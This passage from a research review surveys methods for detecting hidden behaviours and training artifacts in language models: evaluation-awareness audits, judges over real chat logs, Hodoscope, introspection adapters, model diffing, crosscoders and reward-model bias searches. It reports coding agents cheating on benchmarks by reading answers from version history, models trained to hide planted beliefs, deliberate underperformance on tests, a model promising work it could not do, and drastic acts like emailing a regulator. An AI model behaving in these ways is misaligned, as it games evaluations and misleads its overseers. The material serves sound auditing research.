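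Experiments that make audits more realistic give less consistent results. The changes in Petri 2.0 cut signs of evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%, but for most of the models tested, rates of misbehaviour stayed about the same. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, had a copy of the target criticise the auditor's draft messages and choose the most realistic one:

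| Target | Realism win rate, standard Petri | With criticism and selection | Score for concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | rose |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | fell |

The scores moved in different directions largely because the requests in the realistic audits differed from those in the standard ones. In standard audits, the auditor often provoked GPT-5.5 into drastic acts, such as emailing a regulator, by showing it evidence of wrongdoing and bluntly ordering it to stand down. The auditor never did this in the realistic audits. Sonnet 4.6 tended to refuse harmful requests that were stated openly but went along with some that came up gradually in routine work. A change in the score therefore doesn't show how much awareness had been affecting the model's behaviour.

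Ahlqvist and colleagues also used a similar amount of computing to run longer audits with more rollbacks. The worst branch of each longer audit showed more concerning behaviour than the realistic audits did, but it was easier to recognise as a test. Longer audits could still be worthwhile when looking for verbal tics, which a model has no obvious reason to suppress during a test.

### Judges that read real conversations

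An auditor that reads real conversations doesn't have to simulate a user. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), OpenAI had reasoning models review past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allowed it. The models looked for conversations in which the user's mood got worse, checked whether ChatGPT had done anything wrong that might explain it, and then grouped the problems into themes.

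Conversations with worsening sentiment were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. In one, ChatGPT misread an ambiguous request and wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted all of a user's data. In another, it promised for hours to deliver work it couldn't do in the background. In a third, which is closer to the artifacts users often overlook, ChatGPT ended eight messages in a row with the same offer of further help. The judge recognised the problem from the repetition, since a single offer looks normal. Sheahan reports that some problems seemed imperceptible to users, but doesn't say how many.

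A doubled rate still leaves most violations outside the search unless bad moods are very common. If sentiment worsens in a share *s* of conversations, and those conversations are twice as likely as the rest to contain a violation, the share of violating conversations that the search covers is

2*s* / (1 + *s*)

If sentiment worsens in 10% of conversations (an invented figure), the search covers about 18% of the conversations with violations. In the other 82%, the user's mood didn't get worse. The search is especially likely to miss flaws that please users, such as the flattery of the 2025 GPT-4o update, because few people who enjoyed it would have sounded upset.

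Sheahan also compared three OpenAI models as judges. The test set combined ChatGPT traffic with conversations in which people had tried to provoke bad behaviour, and had a higher share of problems than real traffic. GPT-5 matched human experts' severity ratings best, followed by o3 and then o1. The models ranked in the same order on F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged problems that are real). Most of the improvement in F1 came from better recall.

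Adding extra problem conversations to a test set makes the test more informative about recall, but it also makes precision look higher than it would be in ordinary use. Suppose a judge catches 80% of problem conversations and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If half of the test conversations contain a problem, 94% of the judge's flags are correct. If only 1% of real conversations contain a problem, precision falls to 14%, and people would have to check about seven flagged conversations to find each real problem.

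The responses in the test came from GPT-4o and GPT-5, so GPT-5 judged some of its own responses. If a judge learned the same habit as the target in training, it may well fail to flag that habit. The experts' labels would reveal this failure only if the experts had noticed the habit themselves.

### Searching without a named behaviour

A capable judge can also miss a problem because nobody has described it. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) showed Claude Opus 4.6 a coding agent that had looked up the answer to its task in the project's version history. The judge called this "a routine investigation step" and recognised it as cheating only after reading a report of the trick.

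Hodoscope, the tool that Zhong and colleagues built, leaves that judgement to people and helps them decide where to look. It needs at least two groups of agent trajectories, which are records of everything an agent did during a task. The groups might be different models on the same tasks, or one model on different tasks. A language model reduces each action to about ten words on what the agent did and ten on why. The software then places the summaries on a map so that similar actions are close together. For each group *g* and each point *p* on the map, it calculates

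*D*(*p*) = (density of group *g*'s actions at *p*) − (average density of the other groups' actions at *p*)

A high value means that this group does something unusually often, and a person then looks at a few examples to decide whether it is a problem.

The researchers tested Hodoscope on more than 63,000 actions from three sets of coding tasks. It found previously reported forms of cheating in two of them and a new form in the third, a benchmark called Commit0. In Commit0, code is removed from a project and agents must rewrite it, but the original code was still in the project's version history. After the maintainers fixed this, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models' scores fell by about 12 points each.

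Zhong and colleagues also counted how many actions a reviewer would have to read before finding the first clear case of cheating:

| Tasks | In Hodoscope's order | In random order |
|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 4 | 91 |
| SWE-bench | 3 | 29 |

These counts start from the group known to be cheating. A reviewer who doesn't know which group to suspect would have to check several.

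Hodoscope works best for artifacts concentrated in one group, as the goblins were in the Nerdy personality. It helps little with a habit that all the groups share, and a very rare habit may not form a visible cluster. The summaries also discard most of the wording, so Hodoscope is better at finding habits in what an agent does than verbal tics. An agent that put a goblin in a code comment would probably get the same summary as one that didn't.

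*Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also estimates how common each pattern is. Given a general question about a collection of agent records, AI "scouts" read a sample and propose patterns, then "investigators" test each proposal against every record. For example, the system might find that 94 of an agent's 112 wrong answers involving Python code came from code that ran without errors but modelled the problem incorrectly.

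To test the reports, the researchers asked software engineers to use them to improve a spreadsheet agent by changing the software around the model. Six engineers worked from an Insights Generator report, and six from a report that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, produced with several subagents. The unmodified agent completed 27.0% of a separate set of tasks. Its score rose by 30.4 percentage points with the Insights Generator report and by 16.2 points with the Claude Code report.

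The difference is statistically significant, but everyone in a group read the same report, so the study compares just two reports. On a second set of professional tasks, with eight engineers per group, the scores changed by only about one point in either direction. Twelve experts rated the two systems' individual findings from the spreadsheet study almost equally, at 4.25 and 4.22 out of 5.

None of this measures how many patterns the system missed. Manglik and colleagues calculated coverage against the pooled findings of the systems they were comparing, so the calculation excluded any pattern that every system missed. They left the figure out of their main results because it wasn't an independent measure. The engineers' task also rewarded findings that help an agent complete more tasks, so it wouldn't have rewarded finding a harmless quirk of style.

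### Training a model to report its habits

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to get models to describe their own habits. They trained hundreds of versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour, such as bringing up tidal pools in any context or playing down fire risks. They then trained one small add-on, the introspection adapter, to make every version describe its behaviour when asked. An auditor can attach the adapter to another model derived from the same Llama model and ask general questions, without suggesting what the behaviour might be.

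An investigator agent using the adapter found the planted behaviour in 59% of AuditBench runs. The next-best tool in Shenoy and colleagues' comparison reached 53%, though the best tool in AuditBench's own results reached 58%. A model with many learned habits better indicates how the adapter would do on natural artifacts. Shenoy and colleagues used one that other researchers had trained to exploit 52 biases of reward models, which score responses during training. Across 100 general questions, its answers disclosed 16 of the 52 habits with the adapter and two without it. The model had picked up one of the 16 through generalisation rather than direct training. Its answers never mentioned the aim that connected the habits, which was to get high scores from reward models.

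The adapter is best at finding habits that a model learned after it split from the version used to train the adapter. For two AuditBench behaviours, models described the behaviour in 22% and 26% of their answers if they had learned it after that point, compared with 8% and 10% if it was already present when the researchers trained the adapter. Old artifacts that all of a developer's models share would therefore be harder to find this way. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside auditors usually don't have for commercial models.

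False reports are the larger problem. With the adapter attached, two models that deliberately underperform on tests reported similar behaviour in 33.0% of their answers, but AuditBench models without that behaviour also reported it 15.8% of the time. On the original Llama, many of the reported behaviours came from the adapter's training examples.

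## Comparing model versions to find what training changed

Someone examining a single model has to decide which of its behaviors are worth reporting. Comparing two versions makes this easier because any systematic difference is a candidate, even if it doesn't look odd. Researchers call this model diffing, after the "diff" programs that show which lines of a file have changed.

Comparing versions of a model, or model diffing, gives researchers a baseline that most users lack. If training triples a model's use of both "goblin" and "verdant", the proportional change is the same, though users would probably report only "goblin". Model diffing therefore samples artifacts by how much the model changed rather than by how strange the change looks. This sample has its own biases, which depend on whether researchers compare the models' responses, the probabilities behind them or their internal activity.

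### Differences in responses

The simplest method is to give both models the same prompts and compare their responses. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of automating this, using 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. In one, a language model lists the differences between each pair of responses. Software then groups similar differences, and a language model summarizes each group in a sentence, such as "Model A gives shorter answers".

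The other uses a sparse autoencoder. When a language model reads text, each of its layers represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which rarely mean anything individually. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild these activations by adding together a few patterns, called features, from a large dictionary. Because it can use only a few features at a time, many of them come to match something recognisable, such as legal language or table formatting. Kempf and colleagues ran both models' responses through a third model with a sparse autoencoder and picked out the features that were active much more often for one model than the other. A language model then described these features in words.

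The two methods did about equally well on 500 new prompts, though they described differences at different levels. Kempf and colleagues compared the stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a later preview. The language model described the preview as using tables to organise information, while the sparse autoencoder detected extra "|" and "-" characters, which form tables in Markdown, a simple formatting language. A direct count confirmed the change, finding tables in 0.7% of the stable version's responses and 13.9% of the preview's. Equations in LaTeX, a code for typesetting mathematics, rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. Neither change had been documented before.

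Few users would report a table as a fault, but comparing the models' responses easily reveals this change. By the sample-size formula used earlier for job offers, detecting it takes about 57 responses from each model, and detecting the change in equations takes about 330. But a thousand prompts are far too few to detect a change in a rare word. If a word's frequency rose from 1 to 2.75 responses per 10,000, it would probably not appear in either model's 1,000 responses.

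Kempf and colleagues score each description on its frequency *f*, the share of new response pairs to which it applies, and its accuracy *a*, the share of those pairs in which it picks out the right model. Subtracting the share of pairs where it is wrong from the share where it is right gives the net difference between the models:

*fa* − *f*(1 − *a*) = *f*(2*a* − 1)

A description can have a net difference of 4 percentage points by applying to 4% of pairs and always being right, or by applying to every pair and being right 52% of the time. A description of the harmful advice from a Qwen model trained to give risky financial tips had a frequency of 3.4% and an accuracy of 100%. A description of a slight change in tone would apply to many pairs but have low accuracy, and with 500 pairs an accuracy of 52% is indistinguishable from guessing.

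Both methods missed an assumption planted in a Gemma model, that the user is female. The model never stated this assumption in its answers to these prompts. The methods did find that its answers had become shorter and less detailed and sometimes broke off or repeated themselves. Unlike the planted assumption, these side effects were unintended, so they were training artifacts. Kempf and colleagues point out that their evaluation covers only the differences a method reports, so it can't show how many real differences went undetected.

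Training can also change a model internally without changing its answers. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two small open models, Llama and Qwen, on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, then asked them about other matters, such as whether they would let an operator stop or modify them. As the harmful share of the training data grew, Llama's answers shifted steadily. Qwen reasons before it answers, and even when three-quarters of its training data was harmful, its answers looked like those of a model trained only on correct advice. Its internal activity still shifted as the harmful share grew, and when Kaplan switched off the reasoning, its answers shifted too. Whether two versions look different can therefore depend on the reasoning setting, which many operators adjust to save money.

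Kaplan also compared two sets of answers from the same model, which should show no difference, to measure how much variation is noise. This helps interpret a finding of "no change" by showing how large a change the test could have missed. Combining many results into one score can also hide changes. In Kaplan's preliminary run on seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score stayed the same although two kinds had clearly shifted. If one of seven equally weighted scores moves by seven points, the average moves by only one.

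### Differences in probabilities

Before writing each token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Comparing logits can reveal that a word has become more likely even if the model never writes it. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, do this with ordinary web text, which both models read without writing anything. If *x* is the text so far, ℓ₁ the original model's logit and ℓ₂ the fine-tuned model's, the difference for token *v* is

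Δ(*v*, *x*) = ℓ₂(*v*, *x*) − ℓ₁(*v*, *x*)

At each of the first *T* positions in each of *N* texts, the method keeps the *K* tokens with the largest differences. It then counts how often each token made these lists:

*s*(*v*) = number of positions at which *v* is among the top *K*

The result is the *K* tokens with the highest counts. Kocher and colleagues recommend 1,000 texts, 30 positions and the top 100 tokens, which gives 30,000 lists. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a given token would appear on about 30 of them by chance.

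Their hardest test used a model trained to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models. One belief is that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even when chocolate is completely inappropriate. The beliefs came from a 2025 contest in which teams of researchers tried to discover what a model was hiding, and some teams failed after tens of hours of work. Kocher and colleagues used an open copy based on Llama 3.3 70B, which had also been through training to hide the beliefs. A single pass over web text turned up tokens related to at least a third of them:

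| Token | Share of positions where it made the list | Related belief about reward models |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 60.6% | The subject of all 52 |
| Kotlin | 14.9% | They penalise a certain construct in Kotlin, a programming language |
| chocolate | 12.5% | They prefer recipes with chocolate |
| atomic | 11.5% | They prefer answers that give the atomic number of any element mentioned |
| Hindi | 7.7% | They penalise English loanwords in Hindi answers |
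| for | 7.7% | None |

Other texts revealed other beliefs. Multilingual text produced a list with many colour words, which match a belief that Spanish answers score better if they name a colour. School mathematics problems produced "odds", which matches a belief about how to write probabilities. An auditor who used only English web text could easily have missed both beliefs.

A third of 52 is about the same as the introspection adapter's result, which was getting a model to disclose 16 of 52 such habits, but matching a token to a belief is an easier standard than disclosure. Kocher and colleagues had the list of beliefs. An auditor without it would see "chocolate" and still have to work out what the model believed about chocolate, and would have no reason to investigate "Hindi" before "for".

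The ranking also favours tokens whose probability grew by a large factor, even if they remain rare. Turning logits into probabilities adjusts all of a model's logits at a given position by the same amount, so ranking tokens by Δ is the same as ranking them by the ratio of their new probability to their old one. A token that goes from one in a billion to one in ten million has a ratio of 100 and ranks far above one that goes from 20% to 60%, though users are unlikely to see it. A token that goes from 50% to 51% has a ratio of 1.02 and would never make the list. Diff Mining thus has some of the same bias towards rare words as human readers and the ratios that singled out "delves" in scientific abstracts, though it can pick out words that aren't strange or don't appear in a response.

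Diff Mining can also reveal artifacts that nobody planted. Kocher and colleagues used a version that sorts the tokens into topics to examine a model trained on invented documents about cakes and computer code. One topic concerned cakes and another code, but a third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, apparently because the documents had capitalised headings. When researchers mixed more ordinary web text into such models' training data, pornographic words also often became more likely.

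### Making rare behaviours common

Researchers can also exaggerate the difference between two models and see what the result writes. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), from a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, gives the formula

amplified logit = ℓ₂ + *α*(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁)

where *α* is a positive number that sets the strength. In terms of probabilities, this multiplies each token's new probability by (*p*₂/*p*₁)ᵅ and then rescales so that they add up to one. With *α* = 0.3, a token that training made ten times as likely gets a further boost of about two. Eight such tokens in a row would get a combined boost of about 250, before rescaling, which is why a modest setting can make a rare response common.

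In one test, Goodfire fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of it bad. When asked what to do about an unhappy marriage, the model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 tries, compared with about once in 30 with amplification. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer, a tester would need about 30,000 ordinary responses but only about 90 amplified ones.

Goodfire warns that amplification overestimates how common a behaviour is and can't be used to measure prevalence. A fixed correction wouldn't work, because amplification made harmful answers anywhere from 10 to 300 times as common in the medical tests. An amplified rate of 1 in 30 could therefore correspond to a real rate of 1 in 300 or 1 in 9,000. Amplification is useful for showing that a kind of behaviour exists, but testers then have to measure its frequency in the unaltered model. Even with amplification,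 they have to choose the prompts and recognise the problem.

### Traces in a model's activations

Comparing activations can reveal changes that barely show in a model's output. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 ordinary web texts. For each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original model's activations in a middle layer from the fine-tuned model's, then averaged the differences over all the texts.

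The average often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the texts were unrelated to it. The researchers translated the average into the tokens it most resembled. They also added it to the model's activations as the model wrote, which is called steering. When a steered model that had been trained on false facts about baking was asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote a piece on baking cakes.

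They tested this on 33 models with planted behaviours. An investigator agent with these readings and five chances to question the models identified the general aim of the training for 91% of them, compared with 39% for an agent with no readings and 50 chances. The readings also helped with specifics. The agent that had them gave a largely complete description for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the agent that didn't.

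Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. The training texts were all about one subject, so a constant push towards that subject helped the model predict them all. When the researchers removed the push, the models got worse at predicting the training texts, and two of the three models they tested got better at predicting ordinary text.

This explains why mixing in unrelated data weakens the traces. In a simplified picture, suppose the push improves prediction by *g* on each text about the subject and worsens it by *c* on each unrelated text. If a share *u* of the training texts is unrelated, the push helps overall only when

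(1 − *u*)*g* > *uc*

A constant push always helps when the training data has no unrelated texts, but with enough of them, the model does better by applying the push only when the subject comes up. An average over random web texts then shows little. A post about the same work, *Narrow finetuning leaves clearly readable traces*, adds that the unrelated data has this effect because it is present from the start, so even the first steps of training shouldn't create much of a constant push.

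The experiments fit this explanation. Adding 4,000 unrelated texts to 40,000 training documents about one subject significantly weakened the traces. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average score was no longer above the mark for naming the general subject. The mixing sometimes weakened the planted beliefs too, so part of the drop may have happened because there was less to find. Diff Mining picked out more relevant tokens than this method at every mixture Kocher and colleagues tried.

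Minder and colleagues found that ordinary chat training, which covers a huge range of subjects, left minimal or no traces that their method could detect. We therefore can't use the 91% to estimate how many natural artifacts the method would find. The goblins also came from broad training, and a model that has learned to mention them only in playful answers may show no sign of them when it reads a random web page.

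### Features that only one model has

An average can't separate several changes from one another. A crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, tries to do so. It has one dictionary for both, but stores two versions of each feature, one for rebuilding each model's activations. If *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the lengths of the two versions, which are vectors, then

*R* = *d*₂ / (*d*₁ + *d*₂)

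is about ½ for a feature that both models use equally and close to 1 for one that belongs almost entirely to the second model.

Ordinary crosscoders tend to miss small changes, which is a serious weakness in a search for subtle artifacts. They learn to rebuild activations as accurately as possible with a limited number of features at a time, and the features that contribute most to accuracy are those that both models use constantly. A behaviour that appears only occasionally contributes almost nothing, so it rarely gets a feature.

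In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) changed the training to correct it. They set aside 80% of the dictionary for features that the models don't share, and added a penalty for failing to predict the difference between the models' activations. They also included responses written by each model to make the differences show up more strongly. Their version found a feature that controlled the planted behaviour in all ten models tested, while the best earlier crosscoder did so in six. They also checked the method on two identical copies of Llama, and *R* stayed between 0.492 and 0.506 for every feature that could have differed. But all ten models had narrow fine-tuning, and success required only one relevant feature among the top three, so the result doesn't show how many smaller changes the method would find.

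Crosscoders can also compare unrelated models, whose activations have no common format. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) reserve part of the dictionary for each model's exclusive use. Comparing Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, they found a Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Suppressing it let the model discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, while amplifying it produced propaganda. Llama had a feature for claims of American superiority. They also found a feature in an open OpenAI model that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted material, and they hadn't known to look for it.

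Most of the features the method assigned to one model didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. On artificial data with known answers, Jiralerspong and Bricken's design found more of the real differences than earlier designs did, but it usually raised more false alarms. They consider this a worthwhile tradeoff for safety work, where missing a problem is worse than checking a false alarm. But false alarms matter as much as misses when estimating how many artifacts exist.

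The results also varied when the researchers retrained the crosscoder with different random starting points or dictionary divisions. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five runs, the American superiority feature in four, and narrower features, such as one about Taiwan, in only two or three. Repeated runs are somewhat like searches by different auditors, so the number of features that appear in only one or two runs could be used to estimate a lower bound on the number that every run missed. This would require deciding which features from different runs are the same, and the bound would cover only features that crosscoders can represent.

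### A copy that lacks the hidden behaviour

Most of these methods show what changed on average over a set of texts. A behaviour with a narrow trigger may barely affect that average. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, use the narrowness of the trigger to find it. They take a public model that they assume to be clean and train it to imitate the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. If these include no prompts that trigger the hidden behaviour, the copy never learns it. They then run both models on new prompts and score each prompt *x* by how much they still disagree:

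*s*(*x*) = sum over layers of [1 − cos(copy's activations, suspect's activations)]

The cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction, so a prompt that both models process the same way scores close to zero.

One test model quoted Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts, none of which contained the exact trigger, and the group about Harry Potter ranked first. For a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests, the top group concerned automated grading criteria. The method did worse on political censorship in a DeepSeek model, where no relevant group ranked in the top ten. Haselhorst and colleagues had included a few groups close to the triggers, so a fully general set of prompts might have given weaker results.

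The method doesn't need an earlier version of the suspect model, and it can point to behaviours that rarely appear. But it can't find a habit that appears throughout ordinary conversation. For example, a tendency to give cautious advice would be present in many of the 10,000 training prompts, so the copy would learn it and the difference would disappear. The method also only ranks groups of prompts, and some group will always score highest, so someone has to investigate the top groups to find out whether the model has any hidden behaviour.

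### From a list of differences to a number of artifacts

The length of a list of differences between models may have little to do with the number of artifacts. Anthropic's *A "diff" tool for AI* (2026) notes that one comparison of unrelated models can turn up thousands of distinct features, of which only a small fraction may matter for safety. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online publication on the inner workings of AI models, consistently found almost equal numbers of "exclusive" features in the two models they compared. Even when one model was an assistant and the other its predecessor, the interpretable features on each side were active in similar contexts. If the list recorded only what training had added, the assistant should have had many more exclusive features. An exclusive feature is therefore only a candidate, and Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend checking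 whether amplifying or suppressing it changes the model's behaviour.

Real changes don't all matter equally. OpenAI researchers found fewer features that could control a model's misbehaviour when they ranked features by how much their activation had changed than when they ranked them by estimated effect. They expect ranking by activation change to do even worse after broad training, when a model has learned many things at once. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* proposes keeping only the dominant direction of the change in a model's weights. That may help isolate one strong planted behaviour, but it discards the smaller changes that a count of subtle artifacts would need.

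Many of the real changes are also intentional. Google may well have wanted more tables in Gemini's answers, and nobody outside the company can tell from the responses whether it did. Anthropic acknowledges that its method can't determine whether a feature was deliberate. A comparison of OpenAI's models before and after the Nerdy reward would have listed both playfulness and goblins, although OpenAI had asked only for playfulness.

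One artifact can also account for many items on a list. In the test with 52 beliefs, Kocher and colleagues linked 24 of the top 50 tokens to 13 beliefs. Eight of the 24 came from the belief about chemical elements, including "aluminum", "iron" and "copper". Another eight tokens were variants of "AI". Counting artifacts again requires deciding which items belong to the same kind, and fragments of words or internal patterns are even harder to group than users' complaints.

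A correction would have to allow for all of this. Suppose a list has *D* items, a share *u* of them reflect real and unintended changes, each artifact found accounts for *k* items on average, and the search's recall is *R*. Then

number of artifacts ≈ *Du* / (*kR*)

Three sets of invented but plausible values give very different answers for a list of 100 items:

| Unintended share, *u* | Items per artifact, *k* | Recall, *R* | Estimated artifacts |
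|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 2 | 33% | 30 |
| 40% | 1 | 20% | 200 |

Researchers could narrow the range by planting behaviours to measure *R* and checking a random sample of the list to estimate *u* and *k*. The planted behaviours would have to come from broad, mixed training, because narrow training leaves traces that are easy to read.

Even a good estimate would cover only artifacts that differ between the two models, because subtracting one from the other removes any habit they share. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 both mentioned goblins, so comparing them could have shown little change. The comparison also misses habits that both models learned in pretraining, and habits that a developer passes on by training the next model on the previous one's responses.

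Comparing a model with an older version reveals some of these habits. Minder and colleagues could still identify planted behaviours when they compared a fine-tuned chat model with the version from before its chat training. But the planted behaviours had left unusually strong traces, and the comparison also included everything the model had learned to become an assistant. A comparison with another company's model misses any habits the two models share. Human writing is a better baseline for those habits, as the studies of scientific abstracts showed, but it has no logits or activations to compare.

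Each candidate then needs an explanation. If checking one feature takes ten minutes, checking 5,000 would take a person more than 800 hours. Developers can shorten the work by discarding the changes they intended and grouping the rest by cause. To do that, they need to know which reward signals and training examples produced each change.

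## Tracing artifacts from rewards and training data

Most searches for artifacts start from a model's behaviour, but developers can also start from the causes. They can list the features that a reward signal or dataset accidentally favours, such as long answers or a certain word, and then check which ones the model learned. They identify these features by their effect on scores or their presence in the data, so nobody has to notice them in a response first.

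### How OpenAI found the goblin reward

OpenAI's goblin investigation started from a known word, but a search that starts from causes would use the same steps. OpenAI knew that most mentions came from the Nerdy personality, which suggested a problem in the training for personalities. It used Codex to compare responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that contained neither, and checked how each reward signal had scored both groups. Comparing within a task matters because responses to some tasks, such as writing a fantasy story, are more likely to mention goblins and may also earn unusually high or low scores.

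The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out in the audit because it tended to score the responses with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets. This figure doesn't show how much higher the scores were, and OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets. If there were 21, the reward favoured creatures in 16 of them. A reward with no real preference would favour them in at least 16 about 1.3% of the time, so among 50 such rewards, there would be a roughly even chance that at least one did. Luck is an unlikely explanation here, though, because the concentration of goblins in Nerdy had already pointed to this reward.

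The comparison doesn't show whether the reward favoured the creature words themselves or the playful style that probably accompanies them. Investigators could test this by changing "little goblin" to "little problem" in each response and scoring it again, but OpenAI doesn't report such a test. If the reward favoured the style, it probably also encouraged many other features of playful writing.

To find such a word without knowing it in advance, a developer would have to repeat the comparison for every combination of word and reward. With 10,000 words and 20 rewards, that means 200,000 comparisons. Keeping the chance of any false alarm to 5% would require a significance threshold of about one in four million for each comparison. Training produces enough text to do this for fairly common words, but the method would reveal only habits that consist of a single word.

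### How the habit spread beyond Nerdy

The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, yet during training the rate of creature words rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. Suppose mentions go from 1 in 1,000 responses to 1 in 100 with the prompt, and from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 without it. Both rates rise tenfold, but the absolute increase is 100 times as large with the prompt.

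A simple mechanism would produce this pattern. Adding *δ* to a rare token's logit multiplies its probability by about *e*^*δ*, whatever the starting probability. If training adds 2.3 to the logit for "goblin" under every prompt, the word becomes about ten times as common everywhere. We would therefore expect equal proportional rises if the model learned the habit without tying it to the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI doesn't report testing this mechanism and didn't publish the underlying rates.

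OpenAI also describes a loop that can strengthen a habit. Once the reward makes creature words more common, some responses containing them become fine-tuning examples, and the model learns the words again by imitation.

Two findings fit this account. OpenAI found many creature words in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, and GPT-5.5, which never launched with the Nerdy personality, still used "goblin" and "gremlin" more than GPT-5.4 did. But GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the original reward may also have contributed. Retraining the model without the creature examples would show how much the loop added.

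### Features that people's choices favour

Reward models learn from preference data, in which people choose between pairs of responses. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, searched seven such datasets without deciding in advance what to look for. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between the two responses in each pair, which gave 32 candidate features per dataset, and used a language model to describe each one. They then estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of being chosen, controlling for length.

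| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14% |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7% |

Across five of the datasets, 47 features significantly predicted people's choices. Three outside researchers rated all 47 as interpretable and 41 as helpful. Movva and colleagues also compared the features with explanations some annotators had written for their choices. In 60.4% of 5,000 pairs, the explanation matched at least one feature active in that pair, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features.

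The sustainability result may well be accidental. Three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism probably doesn't explain it. The examples suggest that annotators rejected answers that mentioned sustainability because it was irrelevant to the question. A reward model trained on their choices could learn to penalise mentions of sustainability even where they are relevant.

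These are correlations, but one experiment tested a cause. LMArena's users often chose a harmful answer over a refusal. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where this pattern was strongest and trained a small reward model on the corrected data. Accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% with the original labels to 46.2% with the corrected ones, where guessing would give 25%. They didn't train a chat model with either version, so the experiment doesn't show what one would have learned.

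The number 47 depends partly on the choice of 32 candidates per dataset. The researchers chose 32 because larger numbers gave more redundant features. Predictive power is a better guide to completeness. The features provided about two-thirds of the predictive power of a reward model trained on the same choices. The remaining third could come from a few strong features or thousands of weak ones, just as a given missing mass is consistent with very different numbers of unseen kinds.

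Preference data is also a poor place to look for rare features. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 examples from the training data of several popular reward models. When only one response in a pair used jargon, people had chosen it 54.4% of the time. Detecting a preference of that size, at the same significance level and power as before, takes about 1,000 pairs that differ in the feature. If a word appears in one response in 10,000, only about one pair in 5,000 differs, so detecting an equally strong preference for that word would take about five million pairs.

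If paired responses never differ in some feature, the labels contain no information about it. The reward model will still score responses that have the feature, and its scores may reflect what it learned before it was trained on preference data. A search of the labels can't reveal this source of bias, which *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) names in its title.

### Features that reward models favour

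Researchers can test a reward model by rewriting a response to change one feature and seeing how the score changes. This works even when existing examples of the feature are rare, because researchers can add it to as many responses as they like.

Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for five features they had chosen in advance: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they made 100 pairs of responses and had three people judge each pair. The reward models and language-model judges they tested disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons. For reward models, disagreement was above 50% for jargon and vagueness but only about 15% for lists. On average, the features correlated at +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. This is good evidence that reward models favour things people don't want, but it helps little in estimating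 how many such features exist, because the researchers started with five that others had already complained about.

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, ran a more open search on Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model. A language model read sampled responses with their scores and proposed features that might explain the high ones. Other models then rewrote responses to add or remove each feature *A*, leaving the rest as similar as possible. The researchers measured

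*R*(*A*) = average score with *A* − average score without *A*

and *J*(*A*), the share of pairs in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as a stand-in for human judgement, preferred the version with *A*. A feature counted as a bias if *R*(*A*) was above zero and *J*(*A*) below one half. The search kept the most promising candidates, asked a language model for variations on them and repeated the process.

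This produced 17 candidate biases in seven of the 20 conversation topics. Ten passed a final test on new prompts with three different rewriting models. For example, the reward model often gave higher scores to answers with redundant spaces between words and to answers that included invented details about made-up events.

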